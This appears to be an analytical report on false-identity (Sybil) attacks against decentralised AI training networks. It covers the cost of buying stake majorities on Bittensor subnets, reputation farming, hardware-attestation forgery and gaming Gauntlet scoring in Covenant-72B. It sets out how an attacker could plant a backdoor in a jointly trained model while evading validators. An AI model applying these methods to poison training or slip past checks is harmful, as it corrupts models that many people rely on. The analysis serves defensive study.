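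If all 5.44 million TAO on root takes part, it adds votes worth 979,000 subnet tokens, bringing the total to 3.7 million. An attacker who buys tokens from honest holders then needs half of those votes, or about 1.85 million tokens, which is 68 percent of the subnet's tokens. At the average price, they would cost about $3.6 million. If only half of the honest holders' remaining tokens and half of the root stake voted, the attacker would need about 1.2 million tokens, costing $2.4 million.

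Buying on this scale would drive the price up. Each subnet's token trades against TAO in an automated pool. If the pool weights both sides equally, buying half of its subnet tokens costs twice the starting price on average and leaves the price four times as high. Gaspar counted only four subnets where a $1 million trade would move the price by no more than 2 percent. An attack would therefore probably cost well over $3.6 million, and other holders would have some warning.

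The attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, whereas money spent on renting graphics cards is gone. If nobody else traded and there were no fees, selling everything back to the pool would return the whole purchase price. The real cost of the attack is the value the tokens lose before the attacker can sell them.

The cost of buying a majority also rises and falls with the market. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) puts the value of all subnet tokens at about $1.4 billion in March 2026. By July that value had roughly halved, and the cost of a majority in an average subnet would have fallen about as much.

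If a subnet has fewer than 979,000 tokens, root stake can outvote all of those tokens combined, so someone who buys them cheaply can't take over the subnet if root validators vote against the buyer. But if those validators keep the default setting, the subnet's owner already has the majority.

### What holders stand to lose

The main argument for weighting votes by stake is that large holders lose money if the network fails. If an attacker owns $3.6 million worth of tokens and the attack cuts their price by 40 percent, the attacker loses about $1.4 million. Token prices react to bad news. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 24 percent within hours in April 2026 when Covenant, the lab behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving the network.

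The threat of a fall in the token's price deters only damage that traders notice. If nobody discovers a backdoor, the price doesn't fall, and the attacker can sell its tokens at full value. An attacker may also gain more elsewhere than it loses on its tokens. A competitor may want the model to fail, a government may want a hidden way to control it, and a trader can bet against the token before attacking.

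Delegation weakens the argument further, because validators can vote with other people's tokens. A validator with 1,000 tokens of its own and 99,000 from delegators casts 100,000 votes but bears only 1 percent of any loss on those tokens. Delegators can move their tokens to another validator if they notice something is wrong, but few are likely to check a validator's scores for individual training updates.

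A network can also penalize participants by confiscating their stake, as Ethereum does according to eth2book's *Part 2*, but this requires evidence that they broke a rule. That evidence is hard to produce when the offence is a poor assessment of someone's update.

Weighting votes by stake also gives wealthy people more say, whether or not they know anything about training. Bittensor's guide for validators cites a rule of thumb that serious validating requires stake equivalent to at least 20,000 TAO, worth about $3.8 million in July 2026. A validator can raise much of that from delegators, but a skilled newcomer has to win them over. Someone who contributes a good graphics card but owns no tokens has no vote on whose work counts.

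On Bittensor, even holders of a majority of stake can be overruled. Bittensor's *Governance* says that, as of mid-2026, token holders had no on-chain vote on protocol changes and a foundation controlled upgrades through three keys. *SoK* (2024), a survey of decentralised AI, reports that Bittensor's team temporarily halted all transactions during an earlier attack that exploited third-party software. The foundation might be able to use the same powers to undo a hostile takeover of a training subnet, but participants would then be relying on the honesty of whoever holds the keys.

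## Can reputation keep false identities out?

A reputation system gives each participant influence according to its record of useful work. New identities have no record, so if an attacker registers a thousand keys, the resulting identities each start with little influence. A good record takes time to build, whereas anyone with money can buy tokens. However, honest newcomers also start with little influence because they have no record either.

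### What newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyzes whitewashing, in which people drop a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves and an equal number of newcomers replaces them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

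With permanent names, players can keep each other honest by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. With free names, a cheat takes the 2 points and returns as a newcomer. To deter this, being a newcomer has to cost at least as much as one act of cheating gains. Friedman and Resnick call the solution "paying your dues": established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they are established themselves. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of their meetings. The average payoff is then

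$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

instead of 1, a loss of about 5 percent. If players stay for only four rounds on average, the loss is 14 percent.

Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats would be more efficient than requiring dues, but one malicious player or one honest mistake could then ruin cooperation for everybody. In a large group, somebody makes such a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that once these mistakes are possible, no equilibrium in a large group does noticeably better than dues. Honest newcomers owe dues too because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. In BTARD, newcomers must compute gradients that the network leaves out of the average.

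Friedman and Resnick considered charging an entry fee instead, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor honest players. They preferred an intermediary that gives each person one pseudonym per community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom. This requires trusting the intermediary to check that each applicant is a different person.

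### Copies that endorse each other

Many systems calculate reputation from participants' opinions of each other. Douceur's attacker could use false identities to vouch for more false identities, and a more elaborate reputation formula doesn't necessarily prevent this.

A reputation function is symmetric if it looks only at the pattern of endorsements, so that renaming the participants doesn't change anybody's score. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric function can stop an attacker from improving its rank with false identities (leaving aside useless functions, such as one that gives everybody the same score). Suppose A, B and C are honest and X belongs to an attacker, who creates four more keys and has them endorse each other in the same pattern:

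| Original participant | Endorsed by | Attacker's copy | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, X | A′ | B′, C′, X′ |
| B | A | B′ | A′ |
| C | nobody | C′ | nobody |
| X | nobody | X′ | nobody |

As in the argument about two equal camps, the graph stays the same if the originals and the copies swap names, so a symmetric function has to give A′ the same score as A. The attacker started with one of the two lowest-ranked participants and now shares first place. The copies hold half of all the reputation, and with nine copies of the network they would hold 90 percent.

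The attacker often needs far fewer identities. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even from an attacker who can add only one identity. This result applies to PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages by the links between them.

### Measuring trust from a fixed point

The swap fails if the system treats one participant differently from the rest. In a personalised reputation system, trust starts at a chosen participant, the seed, and reaches others only along a chain of endorsements. If A is the seed, the copies score zero because no chain leads from A to any of them. X also scores zero until it does something that A or B values.

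Even with a seed, an attacker can still use false identities to multiply reputation under some scoring methods. One such method, max-flow, scores each participant by the most trust that could flow to it from the seed through a network of endorsements, where the size of each endorsement limits how much can pass through it. Suppose the seed endorses an attacker's identity, X, with 10 units for real work, and X endorses 50 false identities with 10 units each. Max-flow calculates each score separately, so every identity scores 10. None outranks X, but together the attacker's 51 identities hold 510 units of reputation for 10 units of work.

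*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) adds up the scores of all an attacker's identities and divides the total by the score the attacker's honest work alone would have earned. It calls an attack strongly beneficial if this ratio can grow without limit. A training network that adds up its participants' weights needs protection against such growth, which can occur even if no single false identity scores higher than its owner.

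Somebody also has to choose the seed. In *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012), the system's owner sets everyone's starting reputation, and attackers can't change it. In a file-sharing network, each user can be their own seed, since each decides only whom to share files with. Participants in a training run have to agree on one model, so they need a common seed or some way to combine scores from different seeds. Whoever chooses the common seed has power similar to that of the party holding the trusted data in FLTrust.

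### How MeritRank limits the gain

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) conjectures that a reputation system can't cover every kind of contribution, work without a trusted party, and fully resist false identities all at once. A trusted party can check identities, and cryptographic proofs can verify work such as storage or computation, but proofs can't show whether a comment is useful or an idea is good. *MeritRank* therefore accepts that false identities will gain something and tries to keep the gain below a fixed multiple of what the attacker earned honestly, however many identities the attacker adds.

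MeritRank can build on a random walk. A walker starts at the seed and keeps moving to someone whom the current participant has endorsed, choosing larger endorsements more often. A participant's score depends on how often walks reach it. Only the relative size of endorsements matters, so X can't create more visits by endorsing 50 identities instead of one. Nasrulin and colleagues then consider three kinds of decay:

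- **Transitivity decay** ends the walk with a fixed probability at each step, so that trust weakens with distance from the seed.
- **Connectivity decay** reduces a participant's score if nearly all walks to it pass through one other participant. False identities usually depend on their owner in this way.
- **Epoch decay** gives old feedback less weight than new feedback.

The effect of transitivity decay is easy to calculate. Suppose a walk reaches the attacker and then never leaves its false identities. If the walk ends with probability $a$ at each step, the false identities get on average

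$$(1-a)+(1-a)^2+(1-a)^3+\dots=\frac{1-a}{a}$$

visits for each such walk. The attacker can add as many identities as it likes without exceeding this total. But walks to honest participants also end early:

| Chance of ending at each step | Most visits false identities can gain, per walk that reaches the attacker | Walks that survive four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 66% |
| 20% | 4 | 41% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 13% |
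| 60% | 0.67 | 3% |

When the chance of ending is 40 percent, a connectivity decay of one half reduces the gain from 1.5 to 0.75. The same penalty applies to an honest newcomer endorsed by only one person. If a single validator scores every worker in a training run, the penalty applies to all of them.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested MeritRank on 153 weeks of activity by 2,057 people in the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation whose members jointly run a cryptocurrency system. Each like on a post counted as four units of work. The seed endorsed the ten most reputable members equally. After 20 weeks, one of those ten, picked at random, began adding false identities every week. Transitivity decay kept the attacker's gain bounded as the number of identities grew, and connectivity decay reduced it further while distorting the other scores less. The random-walk methods limited the gain more than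 max-flow did.

Epoch decay made the attack more profitable because it gives new feedback more weight, and an attacker can produce new identities with new feedback every week. Discounting old feedback may still stop people from relying on past work.

*Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse, 2023) simulated a network modelled on Bitcoin's, in which false identities made up up to 67 percent of the participants. False identities linked only to their owner gained nothing. But when they also endorsed each other and kept up connections of their own, the attacker's side ranked on average 12 percent higher than it deserved.

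They also applied the method to Tribler, a file-sharing program, and collected a year of records from 27,259 users. Half of the users had dealt with at most one other user. A typical user could rank only 600 to 1,000 others, so at least 96 percent were strangers with no reputation. The design reserves some connections for strangers (25 of 125 in the Bitcoin simulation) so that they can prove themselves. But free identities can crowd honest newcomers out of those places, as they can in BTARD's queue.

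### A test with 300 false identities

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* uses reputation to choose workers, to weight their updates, and to weight their votes on whether to accept a new model. Each worker's reputation is

$$r=\frac{\text{good}}{\text{good}+\text{bad}}$$

where both counts start at 1, so a new identity has a reputation of 0.5. After each round, the network multiplies both counts by 0.95 and adds 1 to one of them. At least three other participants decide which count, by testing whether the worker's update makes the model more accurate on different parts of a public set of 5,000 images. This avoids FLTrust's private dataset, but everyone still has to trust the public one.

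In the Sybil experiment, the attacker added 300 identities to a network of 1,000 honest nodes. The researchers measured how often the network's vote on a new model matched the correct decision, as judged by the public images. They compared three ways of weighting votes:

| Votes depend on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Reputation | 84.2% |
| One vote per identity, after five seconds of processor time | 62.8% |
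| A fixed initial stake | 47.6% |

A fourth system, with one vote per identity and no entry test, also did worse than reputation. The result for stake is hard to interpret, since the false identities must have held tokens to have any votes. The figures come without repeated runs, so it is unclear how much they vary.

A starting reputation of 0.5 isn't much of a handicap. Established honest nodes scored above 0.85. At 0.85 each, 1,000 of them have a combined weight of 850, and the 300 newcomers have 150. The attacker therefore holds 15 percent of the weight, compared with 23 percent if every identity had one vote. To reach a third, it needs 850 identities instead of 500, which makes no difference if they are free. Much of the protection therefore has to come from a separate rule that, for 100 cycles, bars new identities from the most important votes and from coordinating the averaging.

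### Behaving well, then attacking

The false identities in that experiment had no record. An attacker could instead run them honestly until they have one. The developers of OpenCLAW-Nexus call this "reputation farming" and leave its formal analysis to future work. They suggest that fading old evidence provides a partial defence, and their update rule shows how partial it is. If the evaluators judge every round correctly, a single identity's reputation develops like this:

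| Stage | Reputation |
|---|---|
| New identity | 0.50 |
| After 10 good rounds | 0.94 |
| After 100 good rounds | 1.00 |
| After 5 bad rounds following those 100 | 0.77 |
| After 14 bad rounds | 0.49 |
| After 24 bad rounds | 0.29 |

An identity that turns malicious after 100 good rounds has to misbehave 14 times before its trust score falls below a newcomer's. It loses its vote after 24 bad rounds, when the score reaches 0.3.

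Suppose an attacker runs 25 identities alongside 24 honest workers with perfect records, in a network that takes a median of updates weighted by reputation. For 100 rounds, all 25 send good updates, and their reputations rise to nearly 1. In the next round, they all send the same malicious update. They hold 51 percent of the weight, so the weighted median is their update. Their reputations then fall to 0.95, and they lose their majority. With 30 identities, the attacker would keep control for five rounds, and with 49, for fourteen rounds.

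The honest phase is inexpensive. Renting 25 RTX 3090 cards at $0.34 an hour each costs $283 for 100 rounds of 20 minutes. The attacker might need only one card, for about $11, because the evaluators check whether an update improves the model but not who computed it. The attacker could submit slightly altered copies of one good update under 25 identities and earn a good record for each. OpenCLAW-Nexus tests each participant's hardware from time to time, for example with a ten-second benchmark, but one card can pass the tests for several identities unless they are tested at the same time. It also looks for identities whose votes are suspiciously similar, but its evaluators agreed with each other 82 percent of the time, so false identities that vote honestly until the attack may not stand out.

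An attacker could also buy records. A worker leaving the network no longer needs its reputation and can sell the private key, and nothing in the record would reveal the new owner.

If $G$ is the gain from one coordinated attack, $s$ the number of identities, $T$ the number of honest rounds, $c$ the cost of one identity's work per round, and $p$ what the network pays for that work, the attack is profitable when

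$$G > sT(c-p)$$

If the network pays workers as much as they spend on computing, an attacker can build a reputation through honest work at no net cost. A good reputation is normally worth protecting because of the future earnings it brings, but an attacker who joined only to plant a backdoor doesn't have that incentive.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, cheating gains one point, so moderate dues deter it. In a training network, the gain from misbehaving can jump once the attacker's identities reach a majority. Suppose the network pays nothing and control of the model is worth $10,000 to the attacker. With 25 rented cards, the honest phase would have to last about 3,500 rounds, or 49 days, to make the attack unprofitable. That is longer than the Agora run, and honest newcomers would have to wait just as long.

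An attacker can also do the most damage when its updates get the least scrutiny. Simone and colleagues describe sellers who build a reputation on small deals and then cheat on a large one. An attacker in a training run can similarly save its bad updates for the last rounds, when there is little honest training left to undo them. A backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy may not lower the attacker's reputation. OpenCLAW-Nexus tested a backdoor attack but measured only the model's accuracy on clean images, not whether the backdoor worked.

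One weakness in this example is that no identity can score above 1, however much work it does, so reputation fails the splitting test in the same way as capped stake. A network could remove the ceiling and weight workers by all the useful work they have ever done. If 24 honest workers had already completed 1,000 rounds, an attacker with 48 equally fast machines would need 1,000 rounds to match their growing total. But an honest newcomer would have only 0.2 percent of the influence after 50 rounds, compared with about 4 percent for each of the original workers. The rule also gives no protection against an attacker who joins on the first day, when nobody has a record.

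## What does closing the membership buy, and what does it cost?

In a closed network, an admission authority decides who may join and gives each approved party one identity. An attacker can still generate as many keys as it likes, but the network ignores any key the authority hasn't approved. Douceur made an exception for such an authority in his proof. The authority restores the fixed set of participants that theorems about robust aggregation assume, whose number no attacker can increase.

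Suppose an authority admits 24 organisations, and the network takes the median of their updates. The guarantee holds if at most 11 are dishonest. An attacker can no longer reach half by registering 24 keys. It has to corrupt 12 members or trick the authority into admitting fictitious organisations.

The membership list doesn't show how many members are honest, so an honest majority remains an assumption. Hackers may break into a member, members may collude, and one parent company may own several of them. Suppose each of ten listed hospitals has a 10 percent chance of falling under an attacker's control. If these chances are independent, there is a 0.16 percent probability that the attacker controls five or more hospitals, which is enough to end the median's guarantee. If one company runs five of the ten on a shared computer system with the same 10 percent chance of a break-in, that probability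 rises to about 10 percent. An authority that checks only licences would miss the problem, since all ten hospitals could have valid ones.

### A test with hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues built an admission system for hospitals that jointly train a model to predict in-hospital deaths. An issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, checks a hospital's licence and signs a credential for its key. In each round, the hospital posts a hash of its model update to a blockchain program that accepts hashes only from keys with a valid credential. The server that combines the updates ignores any update without an accepted hash.

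In their threat model, the attacker has unlimited keys, a copy of the current model and full control over what its identities send. The researchers assume that the issuer is honest, the cryptography is secure, the blockchain works correctly and the server follows the rules. They exclude hospitals that hold a credential and poison their own updates, although they tested a few such cases.

The experiment divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals. The table shows the results when false identities trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The scores are AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

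| Rule | 5 false identities (33%) | 10 false identities (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Limit on update length | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Credentials, then plain averaging | 0.87 | 0.87 |

FoolsGold did well here because the false identities sent similar updates. In another test, five false identities sent random updates that differed from each other more than the honest updates did. FoolsGold eventually assigned all the weight to the false identities, and the AUC fell to 0.46.

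With credentials, what the false identities sent did not change the result, even when they made up 60 percent of the participants, because the program rejected all 15,785 of their attempts to post a hash. This follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code works.

Credentials did not protect against attacks by approved hospitals. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes, the average score was 0.41 with credentials and plain averaging, and 0.89 with credentials and the median. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend using both credentials and the median. All ten simulated hospitals came from one hospital system's records. Real hospitals may differ in more ways, which would lower the share of bad members a median can tolerate.

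The checks added about 1 percent to training time on a local test network. A round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 in fees on Ethereum, or $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The server could instead check ordinary digital certificates, which would keep out false identities just as well at almost no cost. The blockchain is useful if the hospitals don't want to trust one operator to apply the membership list, because every member can see whom the issuer approved. If the issuer approves a fictitious hospital, the others at least have a record of it.

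### Two training runs with a whitelist

A whitelist is simpler, since the team running the training decides whose machines may take part. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run in which 30 contributors supplied up to 14 machines at any one time, with 112 H100 GPUs in total. The machines communicated over a shared private network and combined their pseudo-gradients with a plain average, so the model's safety depended on choosing trustworthy contributors.

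The contributors included companies, but Jaghouar and colleagues also thank people they identify only by online handles, so getting onto the list evidently didn't require a public name. A contributor with several machines could also have disrupted the run without sending any bad updates, by disconnecting them all at once. When 4 of 12 machines dropped out at the same time, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

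Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, later opened admission for *INTELLECT-2*, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. Validators could check workers' answers quickly, which gave the company a practical alternative to choosing its contributors.

The AI company Nous Research coordinates a training network called Psyche through the Solana blockchain. The first model to train on it was Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* said that the test network would start with computing providers that the company screened centrally and whitelisted, and would become permissionless "over time".

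Psyche had no finished method for checking strangers' work. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which set out a plan to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, called practical verification "still an open problem". The company was experimenting with giving two machines the same work and comparing the results. Correct results can still differ because of rounding and because each machine compresses its update using a slightly different copy of the model, so the company still had to work out how much difference to allow.

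Nous Research later moved on from Consilience to other models. Its announcement *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the blockchain coordinates the new runs with "no human intermediary", but this describes how a run proceeds, not who may join it. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports a run on 24 machines spread across data centres. Neither announces open admission.

### Who controls admission

The main forms of closure differ in who decides, what applicants have to disclose and who can't get in:

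| Form | Gatekeeper | What applicants disclose | Who can't get in | Limit on one party's identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelist of workers | The team running the training | Whatever the team asks for | Anyone the team doesn't know or trust | Only if the team checks who owns each machine |
| Fixed validators, open workers | Whoever appoints the validators | Validators identify themselves, workers need not | Outsiders who want to check the work | Validators only |
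| Consortium | A licensing body or the existing members | Legal identity and licence | Individuals and unlicensed organisations | One per institution, but owners may have several institutions |
| Personhood credential | The issuer of the credential | Evidence of being a unique person, sometimes biometric | People who can't or won't take the test | One per person |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and sometimes a cloud company | The chip's identity and its software | Owners of unsupported hardware | None, unless the network adds one |

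Closing only the validator role keeps false identities from voting on the checks, but they can still submit any harmful update that passes the validators' tests. Everyone also has to trust whoever appoints the validators.

Some membership checks hardly limit identities at all. A contributor to the Agora run needed an access token from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, all machines started with the same token count as one contributor on the leaderboard. But each machine's weights enter the average separately, and someone with several Hugging Face accounts can appear as several contributors. The run also shut out honest people for technical reasons. In *Agora Client*, Pluralis told contributors to use machines in North America and set a limit on network delay.

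### One person, one identity

Proof of personhood is meant to give each person exactly one credential. World ID, for example, scans people's irises with a special device and checks that they haven't been registered before. Another method has people meet in many places at the same time, because nobody can attend two meetings at once. Cryptography can then let people prove that they hold a credential without revealing who they are.

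This works well for votes in which everyone should have an equal say, such as whether to release a model. It works less well for training, because people may contribute very different amounts of computing power. Suppose 99 people have one GPU each and another has 9,901, and every GPU adds equally useful but noisy information. If each person's update counts equally, the large contributor supplies only 1 percent of the average, and the noise from the other 99 dominates. The result is about as accurate as an update from 101 GPUs, so the network wastes 99 percent of its computing power.

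The network could instead weight people by their computing power. It would then use all the hardware, but one person would determine 99 percent of the update, and the credential would not limit that person's influence.

Much of the hardware belongs to companies and universities rather than individuals. If a network required personal credentials, a company could have a thousand employees register and run its machines under their names. Individuals could also rent out their credentials.

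A personhood credential would still help with bans. If it always produced the same pseudonym for a person within one network, as in Friedman and Resnick's proposal, a banned person couldn't return under a new key, so BTARD's penalties would last.

### What hardware attestation proves

Many server processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor signs a report on the software running there, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature comes from a genuine chip. If a network accepts updates only from an approved training program running in such an area, an attacker can't easily substitute a malicious update, so false identities become less useful.

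Attestation doesn't show that two machines have different owners. Someone who rents 24 suitable machines gets 24 valid reports. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that existing attestation can't even establish which organisation manages a machine.

That has become a more serious problem since 2025, when researchers showed that people with physical access to a machine can forge its reports. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual describes two of these attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. With about $1,000 of equipment, an attacker can extract a signing key in less than an hour and sign false reports about the machine's software. Software updates can't fix the weakness. The WireTap researchers recommend "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes."

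One compromised machine could support any number of false identities if the network checked only that each report had a valid signature. Sakurai explains that a stolen key remains tied to the identifier of the chip it came from, so the network can limit false identities by accepting each chip only once. But some Intel machines get a new identifier after a hardware reset, so the limit may not stop an owner willing to reset the machine repeatedly.

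Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on this hardware, closed part of its membership after the attacks. The WireTap researchers had used a forged report to join its test network. According to Secret Network's *Semi-Permissioned Model*, machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud can still join freely. Any other machine has to be whitelisted, which requires approval by a governance vote or by the development team. If a machine's identifier changes, its owner has to register the machine again.

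Sakurai proposes that organisations sign a certificate for each chip they manage. Checking the certificate took about 5 milliseconds on the Intel systems tested. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) offers another way to show that a machine is in a known data centre. Either method would make it harder to pass off a machine in an attacker's basement as one in a guarded building.

But a certificate from a cloud company identifies the company, not the customer renting the machine. If a training network allowed one identity per cloud company, it would shut out nearly all of that company's honest customers. If it set no limit, one customer could rent 24 machines and join 24 times. Attestation also excludes many volunteers, because the protected areas are now found mainly in server processors. Sakurai notes that Intel has discontinued the version for consumer machines.

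### The arguments for closing and opening

Supporters of closed membership emphasise accountability. For groups of licensed institutions, Tertulino and colleagues conclude that the best defence against a majority of false identities is "an accountable answer to the question of who may participate". Other members can identify an offender, and once the authority revokes its credential, the offender cannot simply return under a new key.

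Closing the membership also reduces the amount of checking. A closed network can reject an outsider's update without examining it, whereas BTARD has to recompute some of every newcomer's work. A closed network still has to check its members' work if it doesn't fully trust them, but it doesn't have to keep checking new identities from the same attacker.

Supporters of openness worry about who controls AI. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that concentrating computing power in a few companies and states creates "significant points of control", and that open projects need to pool hardware from around the world to compete. They cite Bitcoin, which grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. Bitcoin, however, pays its participants. Nous Research says the development of superintelligence "cannot be left solely in the hands of a few corporations and oligarchs". Both groups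 were using whitelists when they made these arguments.

The engineer at Ritual applies the same argument to the whitelist, writing that "the gatekeeper itself is a point of control". A gatekeeper can turn away a capable contributor for commercial or political reasons, and a government can pressure it to do so. Lidin and colleagues likewise say that runs with whitelisted contributors do not fully democratise participation.

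Open runs have attracted a lot of hardware. Pluralis reports training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs in a public run. But removing the whitelist doesn't necessarily let ordinary people in. Workers in the Covenant-72B run were each expected to have at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs, so someone with a single gaming card could not take part.

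## How have open training runs handled false identities?

The two open runs by Lidin and colleagues, Templar-1B (1.2 billion parameters, 2025) and Covenant-72B, used a scoring system called Gauntlet. It tests whether a worker's updates improve the model and whether the worker trained on its assigned text, but it does not check who owns the worker. The tests can expose a copied update, but someone who runs many machines under different names will pass them if every machine does its work.

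### How Gauntlet scores a worker

In Templar-1B, as Lidin and colleagues describe it, each round of training ended like this:

1. Every worker wrote its compressed pseudo-gradient to its own cloud storage during a short window. The validator ignored anything early or late.
2. The validator ran quick checks on a large group of workers, always including the current top 15. It checked the format of each update and compared a few of the worker's weights with its own copy of the model. A worker whose model seemed more than three updates out of step failed.
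3. It picked five workers at random for the slower test of how much each one's update reduced the model's error, first on random text and then on the text assigned to that worker.
4. It ranked the five by their improvement on random text and adjusted their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.
5. It multiplied each worker's rating by a second number, $\mu$, which tracks whether the worker seems to train on its own text. The 15 workers with the highest products supplied the update.

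The validator used rankings because the raw improvements were too erratic. A worker that did the same thing in two consecutive rounds could get very different results, but within a round, workers that had processed more text tended to rank higher.

The number $\mu$ starts at zero and changes after each slow test:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)s$$

Here $s$ is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text than on random text and −1 if it helped less, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade. An honest worker that shows the advantage in nine tests out of ten ends up with a $\mu$ of about 0.8. A copied update has no such advantage, so the +1s and −1s cancel and the copier's $\mu$ stays near zero. Each failed quick check also multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its value.

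The model needs protection from a bad worker even before that worker's score falls. With 25 workers and five slow tests per round, a worker waits five rounds on average for a test, and one enormous update could ruin the model before then. The system therefore rescaled all updates to the same length before averaging them. It then kept only the sign of each averaged value, so every weight moved up or down by the same small amount. Lidin and colleagues found that the rescaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine workers and did no harm in a simulation where all workers cooperated.

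Covenant-72B kept the general method with some changes. Up to 20 workers could contribute to each update, and the system scaled their pseudo-gradients relative to the median length. A worker now received a negative score if its update improved the model more on random text than on the worker's own text.

Lidin and colleagues write only that "a validator" selected the workers and broadcast the list, so it is unclear whether this was the validator with the most stake, as in Templar-1B. Workers in both runs could change their own software, but they had little choice about following the list. If a worker averaged a different set of updates, its copy of the model would drift from the validator's, and it would start failing the quick checks.

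### One owner with many workers

An owner with ten machines that each train on their assigned text passes all ten checks. Every machine has done its share of the work, and the validator cannot distinguish them from ten volunteers with one machine each.

An owner could also try something between copying one update and training ten separately. Gauntlet requires a worker's assigned text to be *part* of what it trains on. Ten machines could therefore train one joint update on all ten assigned texts, and their owner could submit slightly different versions of it under ten registrations. Each version should still do better on its assigned text than on random text, although that text made up only a tenth of the training. Whether the trick pays depends on how often the validator notices the weaker advantage. Pay grows with the square of the score, so if the lowest score in the network is zero and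 honest workers have a $\mu$ of 0.8, the results would be:

| How often the joint update does better on the assigned text | $\mu$ | Total pay for ten registrations (one honest worker with the same rating = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 10 |

Lidin and colleagues don't report how often honest workers pass this check, and they didn't test a joint update. The Covenant-72B validator also rejected suspected copies, so the versions of that update would have to differ enough not to look like copies.

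The squared pay is supposed to discourage owners from splitting their hardware, but it does so only if scores rise quickly enough with hardware. Here is what ten GPUs would earn, in units of what one GPU earns alone:

| How a worker's score grows with its GPUs | One worker with ten GPUs | Ten workers with one GPU each |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 | 10 |
| As the square root | 10 | 10 |
| As the cube root | 4.6 | 10 |

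It is unclear how a worker's pay rises with its computing power. In a simulation, a worker that processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one that processed 400,000. But the rating depends on who beats whom, and extra text probably brings diminishing returns, since it mostly averages out noise. The pay formula also subtracts the lowest score in the network before squaring. If a strong worker scores 40, an ordinary one 30 and the weakest 20, the strong worker earns 400 units and the ordinary one 100. An owner who could run ten ordinary workers on the strong worker's hardware would earn 1,000 units instead of 400.

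Splitting has a much larger effect on influence. Every selected worker has equal weight, so in Templar-1B ten of the fifteen selected workers supplied two thirds of the update, while a single worker supplied one fifteenth however good it was. Lidin and colleagues chose equal weights partly to favour a small number of strong workers. The rule does shut out weak workers, but an attacker with ten machines that each qualify for a place would lose nine places by merging them into one worker. An attacker who wants to change the model may be willing to accept lower pay to keep those places.

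Random testing is also too slow to stop workers that turn hostile together. Suppose an attacker has ten of the 15 places in a network of 25 workers, and all ten send harmful updates in the same round. The validator's five slow tests would cover two of them on average. Even if a single bad result removed a worker immediately, the other eight would still hold most of the 15 places. If the updates contain a backdoor that leaves the average error unchanged, none of the ten will get a bad result.

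### What a majority of Covenant-72B would have cost

Covenant-72B averaged 24.4 active workers per round, of which 16.9 contributed to the update. Each update had room for 20 workers, so about three places were usually empty even though more workers were available. The validator had excluded the remaining workers because they failed its checks or their updates looked poor.

A majority of a full round is 11 places. Eleven registrations cost about $1 at Bittensor's floor price and the July 2026 value of TAO, so nearly all of the admission cost was hardware. At eight B200s per worker, 11 workers need 88 GPUs.

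Each dollar of a B200's hourly rent therefore adds $88 an hour to the cost of the attack. In Basu's figures, an MI300X, another data-centre card, rents for $2 an hour. A B200 is newer and normally costs more, so the table also shows two assumed prices, $5 and $8. The run took about 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes each, or 91 days if there were no interruptions. The last 90 rounds, about 32 hours, used higher-quality text.

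| Rent per GPU-hour | 88 GPUs for one day | For the last 90 rounds | For the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $4,200 | $5,600 | $380,000 |
| $5 | $10,600 | $14,000 | $960,000 |
| $8 | $16,900 | $22,400 | $1.5 million |

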